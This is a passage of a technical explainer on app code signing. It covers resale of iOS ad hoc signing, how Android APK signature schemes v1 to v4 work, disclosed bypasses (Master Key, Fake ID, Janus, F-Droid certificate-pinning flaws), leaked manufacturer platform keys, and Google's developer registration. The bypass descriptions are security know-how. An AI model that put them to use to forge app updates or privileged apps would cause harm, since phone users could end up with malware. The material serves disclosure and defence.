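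The site gets the phone's identifier by having the customer install a settings file. Nearly 98% of these files were signed, so iOS displayed a green "Verified" label. But iOS accepts any properly formed signature for these files, including one made with an ordinary website's certificate. The files also collected identifiers for the phone and its SIM card and sent them to outside servers without clearly telling the customer.

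The researchers began with 62 signing sites advertised on RedNote, a Chinese social network. Many had similar addresses, so they searched three months of domain name lookup records from a large Chinese provider for others that fitted the pattern. They found 8,358 candidates and confirmed 3,359 as active signing sites. They could trace 2,454 of the sites to suppliers. There were only 28 suppliers, and one of them served 843 sites.

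The lookup records do not show how many customers the resellers had. More than half the sites had fewer than five lookups in the whole period, so many resellers probably did very little business.

The team spent about $70 on 12 signing tools and analyzed how they worked. Through the tools, the researchers found 14 collections with 8,216 app entries, from which they downloaded 2,654 apps. After they grouped different versions of the same app, about 80% of the titles matched an app in the official store. Sellers most often advertised free access to paid features, then ad removal.

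The altered apps worked by loading extra code libraries. VirusTotal flagged only three of the 8,085 libraries as malicious, but the rest were not necessarily safe. One library for the messaging app WeChat turned text into speech by sending private messages to an outside server without telling the user.

Customers paid RMB 30 to 100 (roughly $4 to $14) per phone. Liu and colleagues put the seller's cost per phone at about RMB 3.4, because Apple's $99 fee came to RMB 688 and sellers could in practice register up to 200 devices per account instead of 100. They therefore estimate profit margins of 900% to 3,000%.

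These margins cover the whole chain of resellers and include only Apple's fee as a cost. Suppliers usually buy new accounts from real developers for RMB 900 to 1,000, or about RMB 5 per phone, so the final price would be roughly 6 to 20 times the cost. Suppliers must also replace revoked certificates for customers who bought a warranty.

Per-device signing is harder to detect than enterprise abuse because each account serves few people. A pirate store can sign one copy of an app with an enterprise certificate and offer it to 100,000 people. Anyone who downloads that copy can identify the certificate, and Apple can stop every installation by revoking it. An ad hoc seller, at 200 phones per account, would need 500 accounts to serve as many customers. Each account would look like one a developer uses to test apps, and the signing would happen on the customers' own phones, out of public view.

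Apple has some useful evidence because every phone must be registered with it. It approves an account's first 10 devices immediately but takes one to three days to review later ones. It is hard to tell a seller's customers from a developer's testers, and suppliers make this harder by spreading customers across many accounts. When Apple identifies such an account, revoking its certificate affects at most a few hundred people. Sellers charge RMB 80 to 100 with a 330-day warranty and RMB 30 to 40 without one, so customers evidently expect some revocations.

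Liu and colleagues reported their findings to Apple and recommended closer checks on individual developers, including revoking profiles linked to known unauthorized apps. They also suggested cutting the life of an ad hoc profile from one year to about three months. Sellers already issue profiles automatically, so they could probably adapt to the shorter limit, but both their customers and honest testers would have to re-sign their apps several times a year.

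## How Android app signatures work, and three ways the check was defeated

Unlike Apple, Google has long let developers sign apps with keys that no one else has approved. A signature therefore shows only that an update comes from someone who holds the key that signed the installed version. Google is now starting to register developers' identities, but phones still apply this check to every update.

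In 2013, 2014 and 2017, researchers disclosed flaws that let attackers pass Android's signature checks without having the right key.

### What a matching key allows

Each Android app has a package name, such as com.baidu.input for a Baidu keyboard app. When a user opens an app's package file (APK), Android's Package Manager checks the file's signature against the certificate inside it. If the phone already has an app with that package name, the Package Manager also checks that both have the same signer. An update that passes replaces the old version and takes over its permissions and stored data. If a forged update to a banking app passed, it could read whatever the real app had saved.

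A shared signing key can also give apps access to each other. Android normally runs each app under a separate user ID, so one app can't read another's files. According to the Android Open Source Project, apps signed with the same key can ask to share a user ID, and an app can limit a permission to other apps with its signature. Manufacturers also sign the phone's system software, and an app with that signature can get the same privileges, so stolen manufacturer keys are especially dangerous.

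Developers whose signing key was lost or stolen used to have to publish a new app under a new package name and ask every user to install it, according to the Android Developers Blog's *Enroll for app signing in Google Play* (2017). Google then offered to hold the keys for them. The developer signs each upload with a separate upload key, and Google signs the version that users receive. A matching signature on such an app shows that Google signed both versions, so users depend on Google to check who uploaded them.

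### Version 1: hashing each file in the package

An APK is a ZIP archive. It stores its files one after another as entries, followed by an index called the Central Directory, which gives the position of each entry. A short End of Central Directory record comes last and gives the position of the index, so programs usually start reading a ZIP archive from the end. In an APK, the entries include AndroidManifest.xml, which describes the app and the permissions it requests, and often classes.dex, which contains the app's code in Android's DEX format.

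Android's first signature scheme came from Java, whose JAR packages are also ZIP archives. The signing tool adds three files:

- MANIFEST.MF, which lists a hash of every other file's uncompressed contents.
- A file ending in .SF, which contains a hash of MANIFEST.MF and of each section in it.
- A file ending in .RSA, .DSA or .EC, which contains the certificate and a signature over the .SF file.

An attacker who alters classes.dex must also correct its hash in MANIFEST.MF. The .SF file then no longer matches MANIFEST.MF, and correcting the .SF file invalidates the signature. The phone also rejects an APK containing a file that MANIFEST.MF doesn't list.

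Version 1 protects only the contents of the files, so an attacker can change the ZIP structure around them. The phone must also read and decompress an untrusted archive before it can check anything, which gives attackers many chances to exploit bugs in the code that reads it.

### Version 2: hashing the package as a whole

Android 7.0 introduced a scheme that treats the APK mostly as a plain sequence of bytes. According to the Android Open Source Project's *APK signature scheme v2*, the signing tool inserts a signing block, which contains the signatures and certificates, between the entries and the Central Directory. The phone finds the block by locating the Central Directory and looking just before it for the text "APK Sig Block 42".

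The signature covers everything outside the block. To compute the hash, the tool divides the entries, the Central Directory and the end record into chunks of up to 1 MB. It never puts two of these parts in the same chunk, so even the smallest APK has three. Suppose an APK has 600,000 bytes of entries, a 2,000-byte Central Directory and a 22-byte end record. The tool puts five bytes in front of each chunk before hashing it:

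| Chunk | Contents | Length in bytes | Bytes in front (hexadecimal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Entries | 600,000 | a5 c0 27 09 00 |
| 2 | Central Directory | 2,000 | a5 d0 07 00 00 |
| 3 | End record | 22 | a5 16 00 00 00 |

The byte a5 marks the data as a chunk. The other four bytes give its length, with the smallest part first, so c0 27 09 00 stands for the hexadecimal number 927c0, or 600,000. With SHA-256, the tool gets three hashes of 32 bytes each. It joins them, puts the byte 5a and the number of chunks in front, and hashes the result:

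- H1 = SHA-256(a5 c0 27 09 00, then chunk 1)
- H2 = SHA-256(a5 d0 07 00 00, then chunk 2)
- H3 = SHA-256(a5 16 00 00 00, then chunk 3)
- Final hash = SHA-256(5a 03 00 00 00, then H1, H2 and H3)

The last calculation has an input of 101 bytes. The developer signs a set of data that includes the final hash, and the phone repeats the calculation and checks that it gets the same hash. If someone changes one byte of an image in chunk 1, H1 changes and so does the final hash. The different first bytes, a5 and 5a, stop an attacker from passing off a list of hashes as a chunk. Dividing the file into chunks lets a phone hash several at once.

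The end record needs special treatment because it contains the position of the Central Directory, which moves when the tool inserts the signing block. If the block is 4,096 bytes, the Central Directory moves from position 600,000 to 604,096. The tool and the phone both hash the record as if it still contained 600,000, the position where the block starts. Otherwise, adding another signature later would invalidate the first.

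Phones ignore items in an APK's signing block that they don't recognize, so anyone can add data there without invalidating the signature. Stegerman (2024) points out in *PoC for fdroidserver AllowedAPKSigningKeys certificate pinning bypass* that two APKs with the same valid signature can therefore behave differently. The app must contain code that reads the added data, so this is mainly useful to a developer who wants to hide something from inspectors.

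### How signed markers prevent downgrades

Phones older than Android 7.0 ignore version 2 signatures, so many developers have signed their apps with both versions. An attacker could try to exploit this by deleting the signing block and altering the package in a way that version 1 doesn't detect. A newer phone would then find no version 2 signature and fall back to the version 1 check.

To prevent this, the signing tool adds the line `X-Android-APK-Signed: 2` to the .SF file. When a newer phone falls back to version 1, it reads this line and rejects the APK because the version 2 signature is missing. The attacker can't remove the line because the version 1 signature covers the .SF file.

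Damaging the version 2 signature instead of deleting it doesn't work either. If the phone finds a version 2 block and the check fails, it must reject the APK without trying version 1. The signed data also lists the algorithms the developer used, so an attacker can't delete a strong signature and leave a weaker one.

The markers don't help older phones, which don't know what they mean, or apps that the developer signed only with version 1.

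### Version 3: replacing a key

Android 9 allowed developers to change keys without publishing a new app. Under the Android Open Source Project's *APK signature scheme v3*, the package contains a list of the app's certificates, oldest first, with each key signing the next certificate. To move from key A to key B, the developer signs B's certificate with A, so a phone that has the version signed with A can accept an update signed with B.

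The developer can also set flags that control what the old key, A, may still do. One flag lets other apps signed with A keep the permissions they shared with this app. The rollback flag lets the phone return to a version signed with A, but it also lets anyone who has A sign new updates. This defeats the purpose of replacing a stolen key, according to the Android Open Source Project's *APK signature scheme v3.1*. Before Android 12, phones needed this flag to undo even a faulty update that had just changed the key.

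In early versions of key rotation, two apps signed with key A could also lose the permissions they shared if the developer moved them to two different new keys. Android 12 fixed this.

Version 3.1, introduced with Android 13, lets a developer choose which Android releases use the new key. It stores the new signature in a block that older releases don't recognize. By default, Android 13 and later use the new key, while Android 9 to 12 keep using the original.

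This avoids the old faults but limits how much rotation helps after a key is stolen. If a thief has key A, phones on Android 12 or earlier will normally still accept the thief's updates. Newer phones are also at risk until they install a version signed with key B.

Android 17 added version 3.2 of the signature scheme in 2026 in case future quantum computers can forge today's signatures. The Android Open Source Project's *APK signature scheme v3.2* requires two signatures from two new keys, so an attacker would have to forge both. One signature uses a conventional algorithm such as RSA, and the other uses ML-DSA, an algorithm designed to resist quantum computers.

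The package still needs an ordinary signature for older phones, so this version has its own downgrade markers, which give the range of Android releases that must use the pair. A phone in that range rejects the package if the pair is missing. Google's *Security for the Quantum Era* says Google Play will generate the new keys for new apps and for existing apps whose developers opt in.

### Version 4: checking an app while it downloads

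With version 2 or 3, the phone needs the whole APK to finish the check, which is inconvenient for a large game. Version 4, introduced in Android 11, uses a tree of hashes instead. The Android Open Source Project's *APK signature scheme v4* divides the file into 4,096-byte blocks and hashes each one. Each hash is 32 bytes, so 128 fit in another block, which is hashed in turn.

A 1 GB game has 262,144 blocks. Their hashes fill 2,048 blocks, the hashes of those blocks fill 16 more, and the hashes of those 16 fit in one. The developer signs the hash of that last block together with some other data. The phone needs only three blocks of hashes to check any block of the game, so it doesn't have to wait for the rest of the file.

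The version 4 signature is in a separate file with the extension .idsig. The APK must still have a version 2 or 3 signature, and the version 4 signature includes the hash from that signature, which links the two.

### Master Key, 2013

In February 2013, the security company Bluebox told Google about a flaw that let an attacker change an app's code without invalidating its signature. Bluebox called it a "master key". NVD's *CVE-2013-4787 Detail* lists Android 1.6 to 4.2 as affected. Edge's *Subverting Android package verification* (2013) put the number of vulnerable devices in the hundreds of millions.

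An APK is a ZIP file, and the ZIP format allows two entries with the same name. Android used one program to verify the files in an APK and another to load them, and the two handled duplicates differently. *Exploit (& Fix) Android "Master Key"* (saurik, 2013) explains that the verifier, written in Java, stored the entries in a table by name. A second classes.dex replaced the first, so the verifier checked only the last copy. The loader, written in C, kept both and used the first. An attacker could therefore insert a malicious classes.dex before the original in a genuine app, and the phone would run it after verifying only the original.

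The most valuable targets were system apps signed by the phone's manufacturer, but the copies on a phone often had no classes.dex to replace, because manufacturers stored the code in a separate file. Some people looked for manufacturers' published updates, which did include the code. The developer saurik instead duplicated AndroidManifest.xml, which every APK has. This method required a USB connection and Android's debugging tools, so it was more useful for owners who wanted full control of their phones than for malware.

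The four-line fix made Android reject packages that contained duplicate names. Google had written it by 18 February, but in July Edge knew of only one phone model, Samsung's Galaxy S4, that had received it. Google Play began blocking such packages and found none already in the store. People who installed apps from elsewhere were still at risk.

Bluebox wanted to keep the details secret until a conference talk in August, but the published summary of the talk mentioned discrepancies between how Android verified and installed apps, which was enough for others to find the flaw. Working attack code was public by 8 July, before most owners could get the fix.

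### Why fixing duplicate names was not enough

The verifier and the loader also located an entry's contents differently. Each ZIP entry can have an extra field between its name and its contents, and the entry's header gives this field's length as a number from 0 to 65,535. The Java verifier misread large values as negative, so it read 65,533 as −3. The loader skipped forward 65,533 bytes to find the contents, but the verifier moved back three bytes, into the entry's name.

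Researchers calling themselves the Android Security Squad noticed that attackers could exploit this because the name classes.dex ends in "dex", the same three letters that start every DEX file. An attacker could place the rest of the genuine file directly after the name and a malicious file 65,533 bytes after the name. The verifier would then read the genuine code, while the loader would read the malicious code.

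This worked only if the original file was smaller than 64 KB and the replacement was the same size. But saurik (2013), in *Android Bug Superior to Master Key*, found the same mistake in the code that read the Central Directory, where it let an attacker combine two different packages in one file so that the verifier read one and the loader read the other. Google had introduced the mistake in 2010 while fixing another problem with negative numbers. Saurik's *Yet Another Android Master Key Bug* (2013) then described a third flaw of this kind.

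### Fake ID, 2014

Android doesn't require a certificate from an outside authority, but it gave special access to apps from certain companies. For example, it loaded Adobe's Flash plug-in into any app that used Android's built-in component for displaying web pages. Android recognized the plug-in by looking for Adobe's certificate among those attached to it.

*Android Fake ID Vulnerability* (Forristal, 2014) showed that anyone could attach Adobe's certificate to an app. Forristal, Bluebox's technology chief, had also discovered the Master Key flaw. When Android installed an app, it checked the signature against the developer's certificate and read the issuer's name in that certificate. It then looked in the APK for a certificate with that name and added it to the app's chain without checking whether the issuer had signed the developer's certificate.

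Certificates are public, so an attacker could copy Adobe's from a genuine product. Forristal made a new certificate that named Adobe as its issuer, packaged it with a copy of Adobe's, and signed a plug-in with his own key. The phone installed the plug-in and ran it inside Microsoft's file storage app, Google's search app and a Salesforce app. The plug-in could do anything those apps could do.

Other targets included the hardware that Google Wallet used for payments and, on some phones, device management software that could give an attacker control of the whole system. Android also let several parties sign the same app, so one malicious app could impersonate several companies at once.

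The missing check is standard in web browsers. Forristal said Android left it out for developers' convenience, according to eWeek's *Fake ID Flaw Puts Android Users at Risk*. Most Android apps had no outside issuer to check, so leaving it out did no harm until other parts of Android began to rely on the certificate chain.

Android Central's *'Fake ID' and Android security [Updated]* dates Adobe's special access to Android 2.2 through 4.3. Android 4.4 used a different web component and was immune to that attack, but the payment hardware was still exposed on phones without Google's patch, which made Android check the issuer's signature. Google released the patch in April 2014, but Tom's Hardware's *Big Android "Fake ID" Security Threat Uncovered* reported that millions of devices still lacked it when Bluebox announced the flaw, because many manufacturers had not distributed it.

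### Janus, 2017

The security company Guardsquare found that a single file could be both a valid APK and a valid DEX program, a flaw it named Janus. Its *Janus Vulnerability CVE-2017-13156 in Android* (2017) explains that a ZIP archive can have extra bytes at the start and a DEX file can have extra bytes at the end. An attacker could therefore put a malicious DEX file in front of a genuine APK.

The version 1 scheme checked only the ZIP entries, which had not changed, so it accepted the file as a genuine update. When the user opened the app, the component that runs apps used the file's first few bytes to identify its type. Those bytes were the start of a DEX file, so the component ran the malicious code instead of the genuine code in the archive.

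The Android Open Source Project's *Android Security Bulletin* (2017) lists versions 5.1.1 to 8.0 as affected and rates the flaw as high severity, one level below critical. Trend Micro's *Janus Android Vulnerability Allows App Modifications* reports that about 74% of Android devices ran those versions. Version 2 signatures reduced the exposure by protecting apps that had them on Android 7.0 and later. In the three-chunk example, adding 50,000 bytes of malicious code at the start would lengthen chunk 1 to 650,000 bytes and change its hash. Deleting the version 2 signature would not help the attacker because of the marker in the .SF file.

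Guardsquare reported the flaw on 31 July. Google gave manufacturers a patch in November and disclosed the flaw in December. Phones with older versions of Android remained vulnerable if their manufacturers didn't supply the patch, regardless of which signatures the developer had used.

Trend Micro searched its malware collection and found one app that used Janus, though not to replace another app. The file began with a small DEX program and hid its main code in the APK that followed. Some scanners would treat the file as a DEX program, find nothing wrong with the small program and miss the APK.

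### Checking exactly what will run

Master Key and Janus both worked because Android verified one set of bytes and ran another. The hashes and signatures were sound. A reader who commented on Edge's article described the problem as "what is being used is not what is signed". The reader suggested that Android extract the parts it had verified, discard the original archive and build a new one from those parts, so that nothing unverified would be left for another program to find.

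Version 2 instead signs nearly the whole file. Two programs may still interpret the archive differently, but an attacker can no longer rearrange it to exploit the difference. The phone must read some of the ZIP structure to find the signing block, so it also checks that the end record directly follows the Central Directory and is the last thing in the file.

In Fake ID, by contrast, Android read the right certificates but passed an unchecked claim about the issuer to components that treated it as proven. A sound verifier has to check every byte that will run and every fact that other code will rely on.

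Windows had a flaw much like Janus in reverse. *On the Abuse and Detection of Polyglot Files* (2024) describes how attackers could add a malicious Java archive to the end of a signed Windows installer without invalidating the installer's signature. Windows read the file from the front as an installer, while Java read it from the back as a program. The flaw went unpatched for at least two years.

ZIP files still cause such problems. *My ZIP isn't your ZIP* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 programs and libraries, written in 19 programming languages, that read ZIP files. Almost every pair read different contents from at least one archive. The researchers identified 14 kinds of ambiguity, 10 of them new. They used such ambiguities to alter a signed Java package so that it still passed the signature check in Spring Boot, a popular Java framework.

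### Verification flaws since 2024

F-Droid, a catalog of open-source Android apps, had a similar problem in its server software, which other app catalogs also use. An operator can specify each app's expected signing certificate so that the software rejects an APK signed by anyone else. Android checks the newest signature version first, but F-Droid's software read version 1 first and did not verify the signature. Stegerman showed in April 2024 that an attacker could sign an app with any key and add a copy of the expected certificate as a fake version 1 signature. F-Droid's software found the expected certificate and accepted the app, while Android ignored the fake and checked the attacker's signature.

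Jason Donenfeld, the creator of WireGuard, had reported the reversed order a year earlier, but F-Droid had not changed it. Stegerman found a second method. If an APK contained two signing blocks of the same version, Google's verification tool read the first block and F-Droid's software read the last.

A phone that already had the genuine app would still refuse the impostor, because the impostor was actually signed with a different key. The attack threatened new users, and the attacker had to get the APK into the place where the catalog collected its apps.

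F-Droid fixed these cases, but Stegerman kept finding others. Stegerman (2025) published a sixth attack in *fdroidserver AllowedAPKSigningKeys certificate pinning fundamentally unreliable*. It worked because the software ignored version 3.1 signatures. F-Droid's technical lead said the software was safe for its purpose of distributing apps that the operator already trusted. He also said the certificate check had no known weaknesses if operators required version 2 signatures or later. The sixth attack contradicts that, since it used no version 1 signature.

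Stegerman recommended using Google's library both to verify the signature and to report the certificate, so that the two results could not conflict. F-Droid objected that the text output of Google's command-line tool could change and break its software. That is a reasonable objection to reading the tool's output, but Stegerman had proposed calling the underlying library, which has a stable interface.

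*A Longitudinal Study of Android Apps Signing Key Protection* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports no severe flaw in the signature schemes of Google's own verification code since Android 9. The flaws disclosed in 2026 are mostly in the code around the schemes. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-49887* (2026) describes a way to bypass permissions and update an app without authorization, which affected Android 17 and a late release of Android 16. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-0089* (2026) describes a missing permission check that could let an attacker install "unverified apps", a phrase that may refer to Google's new identity checks on developers rather than to signatures. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-0069* (2026) describes a flaw in a function that verifies signatures, which could only cause a crash.

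An attacker who gets a developer's signing key can pass the check without exploiting a flaw in it. Meng and colleagues searched GitHub every month from April 2023 to August 2024 and collected 56,510 keystores, the password-protected files in which developers keep signing keys. About 82% were stored alongside their passwords. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 5,673 keystores they could open. The most common passwords included "android", "password" and "123456".

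Many of these keys probably belonged to exercises or abandoned projects, but nine had signed a total of 26 apps in public stores, including Baidu's map app and the travel app Ctrip. As a test, the researchers modified Baidu's keyboard app to record everything the user typed, gave it a higher version number and signed it with the leaked key. The test phone accepted it as an update.

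## Phone makers' Android signing keys used on malware in 2022

A phone manufacturer's key can be far more dangerous than an app developer's key like Baidu's, because apps signed with it can get some of the operating system's own privileges. In late 2022, Google disclosed that malware had been signed with keys belonging to Samsung, LG, the chip maker MediaTek and several smaller companies. None of them appears to have explained publicly how this happened.

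### What a platform certificate unlocks

A manufacturer signs the apps in its version of Android with several keys. The Android Open Source Project's *Sign builds for release* lists five in the standard build, including one for media apps and one for networking. The platform key signs the core of the system, and the matching platform certificate identifies that key.

Android's core includes a package named "android". According to Google's report, quoted in flyingpenguin's *Android Platform Certificates Compromised*, this package runs under a highly privileged user ID, android.uid.system, with permissions that include access to users' data. Any other app signed with the same certificate can request the same ID.

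Suppose an attacker signs a flashlight app with a manufacturer's platform key and adds a line to the app's manifest to request android.uid.system. When someone installs the app on one of that manufacturer's phones, Android compares the app's certificate with the one on the "android" package. Because they match, Android gives the app the same access as the system.

The app could instead keep its own user ID and request signature-level permissions. The "android" package defines many of these permissions and limits them to apps signed with the same key. Android grants signature-level permissions automatically, whereas it asks the user before letting an ordinary app read the contacts.

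The attacker could also alter an app already on the phone. 9to5Google gives the example of Bixby, Samsung's voice assistant, which Samsung had signed with a leaked platform key on at least some phones. An attacker could add malware to Bixby and sign the altered app with that key, and the phone would accept it as an update.

The key gives no special access on another manufacturer's phones, because their core has a different certificate. The attacker must also get the app onto the phone, usually by persuading the owner to install it. The attacker also cannot use the key to send out a false version of Android, because phones check system updates against a separate key.

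### Ten certificates and ten samples

Łukasz Siewierski, a reverse engineer at Google, reported the malware through the Android Partner Vulnerability Initiative, which Google had set up to deal with security problems in particular manufacturers' devices and tell users about them (Google, 2020). According to Rapid7's *Leaked Android Platform Certificates Create Risks for Users* (2022), Siewierski filed the report on 11 November 2022 and Google made it public on 30 November. The report listed ten platform certificates and the hashes of ten malware samples.

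The report did not name the manufacturers. 9to5Google identified some, but not all, of them by looking up the samples on VirusTotal, which often shows the company named in a file's certificate. The companies it identified included Samsung, LG, MediaTek, Revoview and Szroco, which made Walmart's Onn tablets.

The Hacker News (2022) published the samples' package names. Some, such as com.android.power and com.sec.android.musicplayer, could pass for system software. Antivirus products identified programs that display hidden advertisements, steal information or download other malware. One sample, com.metasploit.stage, may have been a test, since it was named after Metasploit, a toolkit that both criminals and security testers use.

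VirusTotal first scanned some of the samples as early as 2016, so at least one of the keys had been misused about six years before the public heard of it. 9to5Google also reports that someone raised the issue in May 2022, six months before the filing date Rapid7 gives. Google may have told the manufacturers privately first, but the published accounts don't make this clear.

Ten is a minimum, since Siewierski could list only certificates whose misuse had been discovered. The Hacker News reported that it was unclear where the samples had come from and whether anyone had used them in an active campaign. There seems to be no published count of infected phones.

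### What is not known about the leak

Rapid7 thought that access to such sensitive keys pointed to a sophisticated attacker, and noted that state-sponsored groups had historically favored this kind of technique. But its quick analysis of the samples found adware, which such groups have little reason to spread, so it suggested that the keys might have been widely available.

The adware seems the better clue. A key that can take over a phone is more useful to a spy if nobody knows it has leaked, and using it to show advertisements risks exposing it. Several unrelated companies were affected, which also fits a trade in keys or a contractor that worked for more than one of them, but there is no direct evidence for either explanation.

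Google called the incident a "key compromise", which suggests that outsiders had copies of the keys. The signatures alone can't confirm this, because an employee or supplier with access to a manufacturer's signing system could have used it to sign malware without copying the key, much as criminals got drivers signed through Microsoft's portal.

According to the Android Open Source Project, some manufacturers keep the private signing key on a computer with no network connection, while others encrypt it with a passphrase and store it alongside their source code. In the second case, anyone who can copy the code can also copy the encrypted key and try to guess the passphrase.

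The 2022 incident prompted Meng and colleagues to study leaked keys. In a public GitHub repository, they found a keystore that matched the certificate on a system component of a Vivo phone. The email address in the certificate pointed to Vivo's parent company. The keystore's password was not in the same place, so the researchers did not count the key as compromised, but they warned that an attacker might guess the password.

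### Why a manufacturer can't simply revoke the key

Apple could stop Facebook Research by revoking one certificate, though this also disabled Facebook's other internal apps for a day or two. But a phone that rejected everything signed with its platform key would reject the core of its own operating system.

The manufacturer has to replace the key instead. It generates a new one and re-signs the core and every app that shares the core's user ID or depends on its permissions. It then builds a new version of the system for each model and sends it out as an update. Phones can still verify that the update is genuine after the platform key has leaked, because the manufacturer signs updates with a separate key.

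Chainguard, a company that sells software-signing tools, calls this remedy fragile. The manufacturer may have to re-sign already released versions of Android, and each phone remains exposed until its owner installs the update. Many phones will never get one. LG left the phone business in 2021, and by the time of the disclosure, phones from 2016 were generally too old for updates from any manufacturer.

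A manufacturer that replaces its key on new phones still needs the old one to update apps on older phones. To fix a bug in Bixby on a phone that still has the old version, Samsung has to sign the fix with the leaked key, because an update's key must match that of the installed app. Key rotation could avoid this, but most phones from before 2018 don't support it.

### Google's advice and Samsung's answer

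Google told the affected companies to replace their platform certificates and investigate the cause of the problem. It also urged all manufacturers to sign far fewer apps with the platform key, which would make the next replacement easier and leave fewer apps for an attacker to imitate. The security blog flyingpenguin criticized the call to find the root cause as "a template, not a recommendation".

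Google said its partners had acted promptly. The samples could be detected by Play Protect, the malware scanner on most Android phones, and by the Build Test Suite, which scans manufacturers' system images for malware before release. Google had found no sign of the malware in its Play Store. These measures deal mainly with the malware that Siewierski found. Google's statement did not mention blocking the certificates, so it is unclear how well the scanners would have detected a new program signed with the same keys.

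Most users were at limited risk because they installed apps only from Google Play. Phones without Google's services, which are common in China, lacked that protection.

Android Central's *Leaked Android certificates left millions of smartphones vulnerable to malware* reports that Samsung had issued updates since 2016 and said there had been "no known security incidents regarding this potential vulnerability". Pete Membrey, an engineer at the VPN company ExpressVPN, quoted the full statement, in which Samsung said it had issued the patches "upon being made aware of the issue". This implies that Samsung had known for six years. Membrey contrasted the claim of no incidents with reports of malware from 2016 that carried Samsung's signature. Both could be true if nobody had found the malware on a customer's phone, but Samsung did not say so or explain what its patches did.

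Samsung had evidently not stopped using leaked keys. 9to5Google, citing the app archive APKMirror, reported that some of them had been used to sign Samsung apps within days of the disclosure. Samsung may have had no choice if those releases were updates for existing phones. It would have had much less excuse for using the keys on new models, but it is unclear from the reports which phones the apps were for.

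### Android 15's limits on platform-signed apps

Android 15, released in 2024, made a platform signature less powerful. According to the Android Open Source Project, manufacturers previously had little control over which platform-signed apps could share the system's user ID if the apps had not come with the phone. Android now refuses to install an app that would share the ID this way unless it is on a list that the manufacturer stores in the system.

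A second list covers signature-level permissions. Zhang writes in *Add signature permission allowlist*, a note accompanying the new code, that an app that isn't on the list doesn't receive the permission, as if it had no platform signature. The malicious flashlight would therefore fail to install on Android 15 if it asked for the system's user ID. If it asked only for permissions, it would install but wouldn't get the ones reserved for the manufacturer.

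Apps that came with the phone are exempt. The Android Open Source Project says an update to a preinstalled app needs the manufacturer's approval only for permissions the original did not request. A forged Bixby update could apparently still use every permission the real app had. Neither page mentions the 2022 leak, so Google may have had other reasons for the change. Phones on older versions of Android do not have these limits.

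The lists also caused trouble for legitimate software. 42Gears, which makes software for managing companies' devices, warned customers that some features might fail on Android 15 until manufacturers added the necessary entries. It strongly recommended postponing the upgrade until then, which also delayed the protection for customers who followed the advice.

Chainguard proposed going further by requiring signatures from two parties, so that one stolen key would not be enough. Manufacturers could also record every signature in a public log that nobody can secretly alter, and phones could reject any app whose signature was missing from it. An attacker would then have to publish each piece of malware, and a manufacturer could compare the log with its own list of releases. If such a log had existed in 2016 and Samsung had been checking it, the company could have found the false signatures that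 year. Chainguard noted that a log for Android software existed in 2022 but that few used it.

### Keys that were never secret

Some manufacturers have signed parts of their systems with keys that anyone can download. Android's public source code includes both the public and private halves of its test keys, so that developers can build and try the system. The Android Open Source Project warns manufacturers to replace these keys before release, because otherwise anyone could sign an app that takes over part of the system.

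Some manufacturers shipped apps signed with Android's public platform test key. *FirmwareDroid* (2021), a study of the software that comes with Android phones, found the key's certificate on 108,983 preinstalled apps, about 12% of its collection. If the manufacturer also signed the phone's core system with the test key, anyone can make an app with system access. If the core has a different key, an attacker can forge updates to the test-signed apps but can't use the test key to share the system's identity. The app count does not show how many phones were in each position.

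Meng and colleagues found that the problem had continued. They examined preinstalled apps on 11 devices and matched 252 of the apps, from seven manufacturers, to 13 compromised keys. Twelve of the 13 were public test keys, and even a Google Pixel had a component signed with one. Most of these keys matched only one component each, such as Wi-Fi resources, so they would not necessarily give an attacker control of the whole phone.

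Android's system modules, which Google and manufacturers can update separately from the rest of the system, had the same weakness. NVD's *CVE-2023-45779* describes a flaw that could allow malicious updates to these modules, and links to research on manufacturers' use of test keys. Fairphone, a Dutch manufacturer, announced a fix in January 2024.

### When an ordinary developer loses a key

A stolen developer's key normally exposes only that developer's apps. In late 2025, somebody obtained the private key for SmartTube, an ad-free YouTube app for Android TV. According to heise online's *Android TV*, the attacker used the key to sign an infected version, which reached users as an update. AhnLab's *Security Incident Reported in Ad-Free YouTube App SmartTube* traced the malicious code back about a month, to version 30.27.

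The developer abandoned the key, created another and released a clean version under a new package name on 2 December. This was inconvenient for users, who had to uninstall the old app and install the new one. Samsung could not have replaced its key this way, because its customers could not uninstall Android.

The damage can be greater if a manufacturer has given the developer's app special privileges. Meng and colleagues found that the leaked Baidu key had also signed four apps that came preinstalled on phones from five manufacturers, including Samsung and Xiaomi. Most of these copies were in privileged parts of the system. A forged update could read device identifiers and the list of installed apps, which Android no longer lets ordinary apps see. The researchers also described, but did not demonstrate, an update that would make the phone crash every time it started by requesting a privileged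 permission the manufacturer had not approved.

The researchers reported the leaked keys to the developers of the affected apps in public stores. Some acknowledged the reports, but only one had finished replacing its key before the study was published.

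## Android's move from anonymous keys to registered developers

For most of Android's history, a malware author whose app Google had blocked could generate a new signing key for free and release the app again under another name. Nothing in the new signature connected it to the old one. In *A new layer of security for certified Android devices*, Frey (2025) announced that certified devices would install an app only if its developer had registered it and Google had verified the developer's identity. Certified devices are the phones and tablets that Google has approved to come with Google's own apps.

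Frey, a Google vice president, compared the rule to an airport identity check, which is separate from bag screening. Google confirms who the developer is but does not review what the app does, so a malicious app can pass the check if its developer has registered it.

The rule took effect at seven app stores in four countries on 30 September 2026. Google plans to start the worldwide rollout in January 2027.

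### How a developer registers an app

Developers who distribute apps only outside Google Play create an account in the Android Developer Console, a new website. A full account costs $25 and requires official identity documents. An organization must also show that it controls its website and provide a D-U-N-S number, the business identifier that Apple requires from its enterprise members. The number is free but can take up to 28 days to arrive. Developers on Google Play keep their existing accounts, and Google registers most of their Play apps automatically.

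The developer then links each app's package name to its signing key. Google's *Register on Android Developer Console* sets out the procedure for an app that is already in circulation:

1. The developer enters the package name, such as com.example.notes.
2. The developer enters the fingerprint of the app's certificate, which is a SHA-256 hash.
3. The console displays a snippet of text tied to the developer's account. The developer puts it in a file inside an APK, signs the APK with the app's private key and uploads it.

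Anyone can copy the certificate from a published app, so the fingerprint alone doesn't show that a developer has the private key. The signed APK is good evidence because only someone with access to that key could have signed a package containing the snippet from the developer's account. An impostor can't reuse the real developer's upload because the impostor's account has a different snippet. The developer never has to send Google the private key, and Google will accept an otherwise empty app with the right package name.

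Android never prevented two developers from choosing the same package name, so Google needed a rule for conflicts. If one developer's keys account for more than half of the known installs, that developer has priority. For example, a developer with 1,000 installs can register the name, and another with 100 must choose a different name or apply for an exception. If nobody has a majority, any key with at least 50 installs is eligible. If no key has that many, the first developer to apply gets the name.

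A developer who has lost the private key can't register the app at all, according to Google's *Frequently asked questions*.

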